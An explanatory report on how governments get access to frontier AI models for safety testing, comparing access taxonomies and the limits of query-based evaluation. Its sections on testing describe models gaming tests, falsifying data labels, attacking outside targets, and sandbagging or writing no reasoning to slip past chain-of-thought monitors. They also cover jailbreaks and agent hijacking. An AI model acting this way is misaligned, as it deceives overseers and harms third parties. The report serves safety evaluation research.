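# Government access to AI models for safety research: queries, internals, weights and training data

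## The kinds of access and what each lets an evaluator do

Government access to AI models for safety research means that a public body can use a private company's model, or get information about how the company built it, to find out whether the model is safe. These are "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and most are large language models. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to customers, who send text in and get text back. A public evaluator may get only the access a customer has, or it may also get a version without safety training, a view of the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, permission to train the model further, the records of its original training or, with the fullest access, a copy of the whole model.

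Researchers distinguish four kinds of access. Black-box access means only sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. White-box access gives full access to the internals, whether or not the evaluator may take a copy. Outside-the-box access covers information about how a company made and uses the model: data, code, documents, logs and internal test results.

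### What a query passes through

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, from a fixed vocabulary. Software splits a question into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, which then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with the model's weights, which are numbers set by training, and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate results, called activations, depend on the input, while the weights are the same for every user and question.

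After the last layer there is one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. If z(i) is the logit of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) ÷ Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j and T, the "temperature", is a setting that flattens the distribution or sharpens it. The server draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next. Many recent models produce a long stretch of intermediate reasoning, the chain of thought, before the answer itself. Developers may show users all of this reasoning, a summary of it or nothing.

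An evaluator with full access to a model can compute gradients as well as run the model. A gradient measures how much a chosen output score would change if an input number, an activation or a weight changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train models, and evaluators can use them to look for the inputs most likely to make a model fail.

The product customers use has other parts besides the model. A hidden system prompt with the company's instructions usually comes before the user's text, and separate classifiers may screen both the question and the answer. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the London defence institute RUSI, distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which is the network plus its interface, filters and deployment setting. The distinction matters when a test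 fails, because an outsider who gets a refusal cannot tell from the refusal alone whether a filter blocked the request, the system prompt forbade it or the model's training led it to refuse.

### What training leaves behind

The developer first collects and filters a very large body of text, then adjusts the model step by step until it predicts the next token well. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on chosen examples or on rewards. When rewards are used, a second model, called the reward model, often scores the outputs, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some fine-tuning trains the model to refuse harmful requests. A version without that training is called a helpful-only model.

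Each stage leaves material that an evaluator could ask for: the datasets and the code that filtered them, the training code and its settings, the logs of each run, the reward models, and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saved during training. The finished weights can't substitute for any of this material because they contain no list of the documents used in training and no record of what the developer tried and dropped.

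### Who the evaluators are and what they want to know

The three public bodies that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while CAISI has far less. Most writing on access is about private auditors, and the RUSI report excludes government regulators from its scope. But the technical permissions are the same whoever holds them, so the schemes in that writing also apply to public bodies.

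The tests mostly address three questions. One is what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or run a cyberattack. To test this, an evaluator wants the strongest version of the model, a helpful-only one with the filters off, and needs to put enough effort into elicitation (getting the model to show the most it can do). Otherwise the evaluator may mistake a refusal for an inability.

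Evaluators may also want to know whether a model tends to deceive, flatter, exploit flaws in how it is scored or sabotage work. Its outputs are suspect evidence of this because it may recognise that it is being tested or underperform on purpose (known as sandbagging). Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception, raised this concern about the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Examining a model's reasoning or activations might help settle such cases.

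The last question is whether the safeguards hold when somebody tries to get past them. To test this, the evaluator needs the same product that users get. Brundage and colleagues note that tests of a single system may require unlimited queries, but that a test of a company's wider abuse detection is not informative if the evaluator's accounts get special treatment. Such a test might check whether the company notices a harmful task split into innocent pieces across several accounts. No single version of a model serves all three questions, and an agreement that grants only "access to the model" leaves the version unspecified.

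### Casper's scheme, and the matter of the copy

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) matches kinds of access to audit techniques, and later schemes build on it. With queries alone, an auditor can run test sets, write attacks by hand, use a program to vary prompts and keep those that work, or build an attack on a freely available model and try it on the closed one. Token probabilities add attacks that follow small rises in the chance of a forbidden answer. Gradients make the search for bad inputs far more direct. With weights and activations, the auditor can mount latent-space attacks, which alter the activations during computation instead of the text, and can use mechanistic interpretability to try to work out which internal computations produce a behaviour. Fine-tuning brings out abilities that earlier training suppressed but did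 not remove.

Outside-the-box access lets an auditor read a model's documentation, examine methods and data, use the source code, and design tests that complement the developer's own. Unlike the other kinds of access, it does not by itself let the auditor query the model.

The grey-box category has been loosely defined from the start. Casper and colleagues define it to include embeddings, activations and sampling probabilities, and describe many "shades of grey", but in their table the only technique grey-box access adds to black-box access is the attack guided by probabilities. Closest to white-box access they place "de facto white-box" access, which lets auditors indirectly run any process they like on the model but not copy its parameters. In the table, it allows every technique that white-box access does and differs only in the row for "copying system parameters".

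If an interface lets evaluators run whatever they want, giving them a copy of the weights changes who controls the work but not what they can find out about the model. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can log the work, refuse a request or end the arrangement. With a copy, evaluators can work unobserved and repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. Anyone who steals that copy can also run it without the developer's filters, and can probably remove its refusals. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid nearly all of a model's safety training.

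That argument assumes an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure, and Casper and colleagues call designing one an open research problem. A rule against releasing any weights would not be enough to solve it. They argue that releasing a small subset of weights is unlikely to endanger anyone, while other numbers can reveal the weights. For example, an evaluator who can read both the activation *a* that enters a connection and the product *wa* that comes out can divide *wa* by *a* to get the weight *w*, even though the interface never transmitted it.

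### Adding information and time

The 2024 scheme's "outside-the-box" category covers everything from a two-page model summary to the complete training data, and the scheme doesn't account for how long an evaluator has access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues therefore treat model access, information and time as separate choices in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). They divide information into four types (training data, deployment settings, internal evaluations and safety mitigations) and grade each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. They also contrast access periods of one to three weeks, in which evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, with periods of 20 business days or more.

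They then combine the three choices into access levels, which they propose as interpretations of the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for.

- AL1 gives black-box access with minimal information and at least 20 business days. It is more generous than it sounds, since it includes checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the chain of thought and the ability to switch filters on and off.
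- AL2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over sampling, token probabilities and the responses of the safety filters, together with a detailed description of how the company ran its own evaluations.
- AL3 opens activations, gradients, logits and the filters themselves, allows fine-tuning with a custom loss function (the formula that training tries to minimise), and adds a breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and more than 20 business days.

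The access levels do not fully match the taxonomy they are based on. Charnock and colleagues list viewing logits and some activations as grey-box methods, but AL2, their grey-box level, includes neither. AL1 already includes items on safety mitigations that they elsewhere grade as substantial, such as the architecture of the filters. These mismatches are not a serious fault in a scheme they describe as a starting point. But because "AL2" is shorthand for a particular list, a reader needs that list to know what access the label covers.

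### The same label for different things

Classifications differ more between authors, most clearly on fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box when evaluators train on their own data, and white-box only when they can also use a custom loss function. Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning under outside-the-box access, alongside source code and organisational records. The authors are probably sorting by different criteria. Rival schools of thought can't explain the differences, because Stephen Casper is an author of all three papers and both 2026 papers appeared in the same January. Fine-tuning is technically deep access because it changes the weights, but it is also an ordinary product feature, which OpenAI has offered on GPT-3.5 through an interface that doesn't expose the weights.

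Papers also classify raw chain of thought differently. Charnock and colleagues treat it as black-box access, part of AL1, because it is text that the model outputs. Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels but move both raw chain of thought and system prompts up to AL2. Brundage and colleagues call it grey-box in their glossary, but list it beside "black-box API access" at the lowest of their own four grades. Those grades, called AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), rate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They are easy to confuse with AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives.

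Access to helpful-only models counts as black-box in one of the January papers and outside-the-box in the other. Casper and colleagues classify training data as outside-the-box and the RUSI report classifies it as white-box, while Brundage and colleagues classify it one way in a table and the other way in a glossary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, differs most from the others. It defines grey-box access as logs, prompts and records of tool use, with no model internals, whereas Casper and colleagues use the term for access to some of the internals. It also treats an external regulator as the typical black-box investigator, but *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) assigns regulators grey-box or white-box access. A ministry that wants logits and negotiates for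 "grey-box access" could therefore receive server logs instead.

### Why permissions say more

A list of concrete permissions avoids this and helps readers judge how far to trust a result. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gave no useful help with a dangerous pathogen. That finding is evidence about the model if the evaluator had a helpful-only version and could fine-tune it, but it may reflect only the filters if the evaluator had the filtered product. Both tests might appear in a public report as "external evaluation". Casper and colleagues also concluded in 2024 that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing the access and methods behind it.

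Permission to test a model needs to come with specific terms. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators run into very low rate limits, mid-test updates that invalidate earlier results, and providers that switch to a weaker model under heavy load without saying so. A useful agreement would specify the model version, the number of queries, the dates and who may see the evaluator's prompts.

Deeper access can only partly make up for other limits on an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities yield firmer statistics from fewer samples, which helps an evaluator who is short of time. But they conclude that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", a claim they support with examples rather than measurements. Information cannot replace depth. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that some trigger sets off, remains very hard to find through queries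 even for someone who has the whole dataset and the model's specification. Depth cannot replace information either, because fine-tuning depends on code and settings that developers often spend weeks or months getting right. An evaluator who has the weights but not the settings may run a poor fine-tune and mistake the weak result for a missing ability. Both depth and documents take time to use. The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, so gradients or a thousand pages of training records would have been of little use to them.

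The table lists the main permissions separately, with the labels that the authors above have attached to each.

| Permission | What it lets an evaluator do | Labels in use |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | Run test questions; search for prompts that defeat the safeguards | Black-box |
| Raw chain of thought | Read the reasoning; help tell a refusal or deliberate underperformance from inability | Black-box; grey-box |
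| Switching filters on and off | Test the model and its filters apart | Black-box |
| Helpful-only model | Measure capability without refusals | Black-box; outside-the-box |
| Queries to checkpoints | Compare the model at several moments of its training | Black-box |
| Token probabilities and logits | Estimate how likely an answer is without repeated sampling; guide attacks | Grey-box; white-box if the evaluator may also change them |
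| Responses of the safety filters | See how a filter judged a prompt or answer, and aim at weak spots | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Bring out abilities that prompting misses | Grey-box; white-box; outside-the-box |
| Fine-tuning with a custom loss function | Choose what the further training optimises | White-box; outside-the-box |
| Reading activations | Study internal computations; look for signs of sandbagging | Grey-box for some, white-box for all |
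| Gradients | Search efficiently for inputs or internal changes that cause failure | White-box |
| Changing activations or weights in place | Mount latent-space attacks; test how well safety training survives tampering | White-box |
| A copy of the weights | Run any test on that version of the model, on machines outside the developer's control | White-box |
| Training data | Trace behaviour to its sources; check for poisoned documents and leaked test questions | Outside-the-box; white-box |
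| Training code, settings and logs | Reuse the developer's methods; spot shortcuts | Outside-the-box; white-box |
| Reward models | See which outputs the training favoured | No settled label |
| Internal test results | Aim at gaps in the developer's testing; check its claims | Outside-the-box |
| Working time | Design, debug and repeat tests | A separate dimension for Charnock and colleagues |

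## Testing a model through queries alone

Outside evaluators most often get access to a model through queries. Charnock and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that companies often restrict evaluators to black-box testing, sometimes with access to the chain of thought. This testing can show that a model is dangerous, but it is much more doubtful that it can show a model is safe. Most of the dispute about access stems from that difference.

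### From test design to verdict

A test of dangerous capabilities uses questions or tasks that stand in for a particular harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, describes tests of whether Astra could help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI assumed that novices mainly lack practical laboratory skill, so it chose tests of that skill. One used 322 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Each question describes a laboratory problem and offers four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. The 36 virologists SecureBio had recruited averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold at 31%, its estimate for an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 55.78%. Astra passed the thresholds on three of four such tests,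 and OpenAI treated it as having "High" biological and chemical capability, a level that calls for stronger safeguards.

An evaluator's choices, such as how to count refusals, can change the verdict. On 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%. Most of its misses were refusals or deliberately incomplete answers, and when OpenAI counted those as correct, the score rose to 90%, above the baseline.

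Test results also depend on how much effort goes into the testing. AISI has shown that standard evaluations cap the computing power an AI agent may use, and that raising the cap changes the measured capability. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on capability, because better prompts, further training or longer runs might reveal more.

A high score can mislead too. In one protein-binding test, OpenAI gave the model five candidates without telling it that exactly one worked. Some interim versions inferred this from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". OpenAI discovered the problem by reading transcripts and is retiring the test. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An evaluator who counts correct answers without reading how the model reached them may therefore be measuring the wrong thing.

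### The public product and the pre-release version

An evaluator who can only use the commercial product has three problems, according to Charnock and colleagues. The product's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, rate limits may keep the sample too small for a statistically significant result, and the evaluator can find any danger only after release.

Some evaluators get broader query access before release. For Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio a helpful-only version and a second pre-release version for capability tests, and switched off its safety classifiers for those tests. SecureBio also received two configurations with safeguards in place. An evaluator with all of these can ask the same question with and without the protections and see which of them stopped the answer. This is still black-box access, because SecureBio saw none of the model's internal computations.

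Helpful-only versions do not always score higher than ordinary ones. When OpenAI tested how well Astra could predict the effects of mutations on a human protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On a test about how coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version scored higher, with 0.45 against 0.42. The difference in training between the two versions may affect other abilities, or the gaps may be noise. Either way, it makes sense to run both versions and use the higher score, as OpenAI did for the protein test.

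Even generous query access can leave gaps in what evaluators see. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, including two with high-volume access and a visible chain of thought. It had never had access to the chain of thought of the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to compare Astra's reasoning with that of the older GPT-5.5. AISI found that the interface often failed to supply summaries of the model's reasoning, with up to 80% missing on long simulated cyberattacks.

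### The argument against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argue that some weaknesses of black-box testing remain however well it is done. The most basic is that there are too many possible inputs to test. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of just 20 tokens, and real prompts can run to many thousands. Evaluators therefore have to guess which inputs matter. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that this works badly for failures that ordinary test sets miss, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and backdoors. Some prompts that defeat language models look like gibberish to people, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them.

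Casper and colleagues also object that queries do not let an evaluator study the parts of a system separately. This objection applies fully to the public product, where an evaluator cannot tell whether the model or a filter caused a refusal, but it is much weaker when the developer lets evaluators switch the filters off.

Another objection is that results depend on the prompts the evaluator writes. AISI found in 2026 that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it tells users what they want to hear. Developers who know the test can make the problem worse by correcting the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Richer black-box access does little to solve this, although more time and queries let an evaluator try more phrasings.

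A model's own explanations are a poor substitute for seeing its computations. Casper and colleagues cite work showing that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them. In one OpenAI test of Astra, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted the model's answers, but the rationale in its chain of thought often appeared independent of that opinion.

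Casper and colleagues conclude that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. An evaluator can prove that a failure exists by triggering it, but has to make assumptions about untested inputs to argue that no failure exists.

### What a clean record proves

The usual assumption is that the test queries are a random sample of the queries the model will face. Suppose each query has the same probability *p* of causing a failure, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* queries is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

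(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately

p ≤ 3/n.

| Queries without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion similar queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
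| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

An evaluator who sees no failures in 10,000 queries still can't rule out 300,000 failures in a billion similar ones. The true number may be far lower, or zero. But if the failure rate were that high, another 10,000 queries would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

Small samples can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI describes one of Apollo's simulations, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, an evaluator limited to 500 runs would have had a 43% chance of seeing no falsified labels. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, which puts the upper bound on the rate for that version of the task at 0.015%.

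The formula also gives too low a bound for tests as people actually run them. Ten thousand queries made by rewording 100 questions are not independent samples, and in the worst case they give little more information than 100 queries, with a bound near 3%. If the grader (often another language model) detects only half of all failures, the bound doubles.

More queries do not help if they come from the wrong distribution. AISI put Astra into simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) on outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500, or 0.4%. An evaluator who tested only the second wording would have had no statistical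 warning of the higher rate under the first. The problem is worse with deliberate misuse, because attackers search for inputs on which the model fails instead of drawing from ordinary traffic.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, breaks the assumption that test queries resemble those in deployment, and this is hard to fix. If a model can tell tests from real use and acts differently in each, its test behaviour is not a representative sample of its behaviour in deployment. Running more of the same queries makes the estimate more precise but no more relevant to deployment.

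Evaluators mostly measure a model's awareness of being evaluated by looking for statements of it in the chain of thought. Apollo found that Astra expressed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum setting. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. Because of Astra's rates and the short testing period, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

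OpenAI tried to get around the problem by making its test look like real work. It took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn, and used another model to simulate the tools' responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every case in which either model expressed suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is some reassurance, but the exclusion would miss any suspicion the models did not write down. OpenAI also found that the models reasoned slightly more about grading and monitoring as training progressed.

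A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it believes nothing in the simulation is real. In AISI's supply-chain tests, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, the 12% is much weaker evidence of what it would do outside one. AISI could not yet tell how much these suspicions influenced the model. But it noted that other companies' models had wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope, so a model can do harm even when it believes the setting is fake.

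Building a convincing test is getting harder too. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Sandbagging is harder to detect than refusal because a sandbagged answer looks like an ordinary mistake. Evaluators can see a refusal and correct for it, as OpenAI did with its biology scores. Repeating the question does not expose sandbagging if the model underperforms every time.

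OpenAI tested how well it could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling its models to do it. On multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, both Astra and Sol lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then had a monitoring model read the chain of thought for signs of deliberate failure. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly 100% of Sol's sandbagged answers and fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which looked at the whole record of each run, caught almost none from either model on these questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

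These results show what models can do when instructed. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a trade association's summary of findings from December 2025, AISI had not detected any model sandbagging intentionally in its testing runs. Earlier that month, AISI had published an auditing game comparing ten detection methods, and it warned that its methods may work less well on more capable models. The absence of detected cases is less reassuring now that OpenAI's results show a current model can sandbag without being noticed.

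### What the chain of thought adds

Access to the raw chain of thought is the most useful addition to plain queries for problems of this kind. The chain of thought may also contain dangerous reasoning that doesn't appear in the answer. OpenAI compared monitors given only a model's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or all of these. Monitors given the reasoning did substantially better than those given only actions and outputs.

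Astra's chain of thought is less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, reported a decrease in "monitorability", the extent to which a monitor can detect misbehaviour. Much of the decline came from Astra writing shorter reasoning, which left out the evidence a monitor needs, or sometimes no reasoning at all. Most of the gap closed at longer reasoning lengths, though not in every test.

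Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models problems with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to alternate upper-case and lower-case letters. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk with a ceramic mug and then answered correctly.

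AISI's own tests supported the same conclusion. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written reasoning, using the time the problem would take a person as the measure of difficulty. At a 50% success rate, the figure was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. Evaluators have less reasoning to read when a model can solve harder problems without writing anything down.

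In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and gave a monitor only Astra's chain of thought. The monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a message telling Astra that such a monitor was watching, without asking it to hide anything, the detection rate fell substantially, and Astra carried out some successful attacks without writing any reasoning. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every attack. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary text, so tasks that require long reasoning probably remain visible for now.

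OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol. It also concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought. Raw reasoning is still worth requesting for a government evaluator, but a clean chain of thought from Astra is weaker evidence than one from GPT-5.5.

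AISI had expected pressure of this sort. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, NGOs and universities, and identifies more than twenty ways in which current auditing and monitoring methods could degrade. AISI's May 2026 summary of that work, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, describes existing techniques as largely working well for the systems of the time, but relying on properties that are likely to erode, such as reasoning in readable text. The experts disagreed about whether future models will reason entirely in hidden internal states, which would remove the chain of thought as a source of evidence, and about whether "honeypots", staged opportunities to misbehave, yield meaningful evidence at all. AISI reached its fairly favourable view of existing methods more than three months before OpenAI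 published the Astra results.

### The case for query testing

Even so, evaluators have found serious flaws by querying models and reading their outputs. The best-known government examples are from 2025, when CAISI and AISI tested the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, a news report based on posts by the two companies, describes the results. Working with OpenAI, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that the company's engineers had at first considered useless to an attacker. The researchers combined them with a known technique for hijacking AI agents and could take over another user's agent about half the time. At Anthropic, government testers found several ways to get hidden instructions past the protections of its Claude models. They also found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful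 requests. Anthropic judged the jailbreak so severe that it restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

These results support testing through queries, but they don't show that access to the public product alone is enough. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitoring models. Anthropic gave the testers access to its classifier system and said afterwards that deeper access could lead to more sophisticated discoveries. CyberScoop doesn't say which flaws ordinary queries would have revealed and which the testers needed the extra material to find.

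A more general argument for queries is that they test what people use. A customer or an attacker meets the model together with its filters and system prompt, and studying the weights alone would not show how well these work together. Most outside attackers can also only query the model, so a tester with the same limits learns how difficult an attack is. Google went much further when it lobbied the EU in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and argue that deeper access finds more problems even in a system the public will only query. They concede that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones, and that people write some of the most effective prompts.

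Queries are also enough to establish that a dangerous capability exists. OpenAI set Astra to work on a widely used web browser and gave it source code and standard research tools. OpenAI's experts supervised but gave no hints. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a build that turned out to lack some of the normal protections, and after another 12 hours it had one that worked on the official release. Results like this, which didn't require looking inside the model, led OpenAI to rate Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a higher level than "High".

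Testers can measure how much effort it takes to bypass a model's safeguards even when they can't show that no attack exists. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's announcement of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, every system AISI tested could still be bypassed in some way. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. A government can track this time from one release to the next. But it depends on the best method the testers have, and in February 2026, two months after the trends report, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

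## Token probabilities and logits

Customers usually see only the tokens in a model's output, not the probabilities they were sampled from. An evaluator who can also see those probabilities learns more from each query. So does anyone trying to work out how the developer built the model, which is probably why most developers now show very little of this information.

### The probability of a whole answer

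The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials would be about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding the same number to all three logits would not change the probabilities, so someone who sees only the probabilities can work out the gaps between logits but not the logits themselves. Interfaces that show token probabilities usually return their logarithms, called log-probabilities.

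The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place. For a prompt x and an answer of n tokens y1 to yn,

P(answer) = p(y1 | x) × p(y2 | x, y1) × … × p(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1).

If each token in a ten-token answer has a probability of 25%, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million, so the model would almost never write it. An evaluator can still measure that probability in a single pass if the interface lets them submit the answer for the model to score. An interface that shows log-probabilities only for tokens the model generates doesn't allow this.

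### Less noise in multiple-choice tests

Chance enters a multiple-choice test in two ways. The questions are a sample of those the test could have asked, and the model's answer to each one is a draw from its probabilities. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the variance of the average score over n questions as

(Var(x) + E[σ²]) ÷ n,

where x is the model's expected score on a question and σ² is the variance of its actual score around that expectation. If a model gives the right option a probability of 70%, a single query scores either 1 or 0. Reading the probability gives 0.7 immediately, and the second term disappears.

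In Miller's example, expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance from the choice of questions is then 1/12 and the variance from sampling answers is 1/6, so reading the probabilities cuts the total by two-thirds. On a test of 300 questions, the standard error would fall from 2.9 percentage points to 1.7, the same improvement as tripling the number of questions. An evaluator without the probabilities could get most of this reduction by asking each question six times, which cuts the variance by five-ninths. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero instead, because that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance from the choice of questions.

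The method works only when the model answers without a chain of thought. If the model reasons first, the probability of its final choice depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run, so the evaluator still has to sample several answers. The gain is therefore smaller for current models, which often reason at length, and for tests of agents on long tasks.

### Estimating rare outputs

Token probabilities are more useful for outputs that are too rare to find by sampling. An output with a probability of one in a million needs about three million samples for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, while computing its probability takes one forward pass. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that plain sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero for very rare behaviour, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one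 of 10^-20.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such probabilities to predict how a model would respond to many more queries than the test contained. They had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries about each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each query, they computed the probability that the target model would reply with one specified sentence of harmful instructions. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to try to forecast the highest probability in a separate set of 10,000 to 90,000.

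Their forecast converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line. They then set the share to one in 90,000 to estimate the score of the worst query out of 90,000.

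The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The new method underestimated the risk, which falsely reassures developers, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler one. The forecasts are rough, but they are more informative than a test that records no failures. Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. A public product would meet neither condition, because it handles billions of queries from people who change their tactics.

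Scoring one sentence also misses the enormous number of other ways to word a harmful answer. A sentence that lists the same ingredients in another order, for example, has its own probability. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings an evaluator can think of gives only a lower bound on the probability of the behaviour. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were still fairly accurate, but the experiment required a million or more answers and did not use token probabilities.

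In a later project partly funded by AISI, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from that version and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. A judge model classifies the answers as harmful or not, so the method covers all wordings without anyone having to list them in advance. On small open models, the estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimates also depended heavily on how a request was phrased. Rewording one request to the model Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

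This method needs the weights, although Angell and colleagues suggest that a future version might need only the logits and the ability to write the start of the model's answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also relies on deeper access, because its sampling method works on activations.

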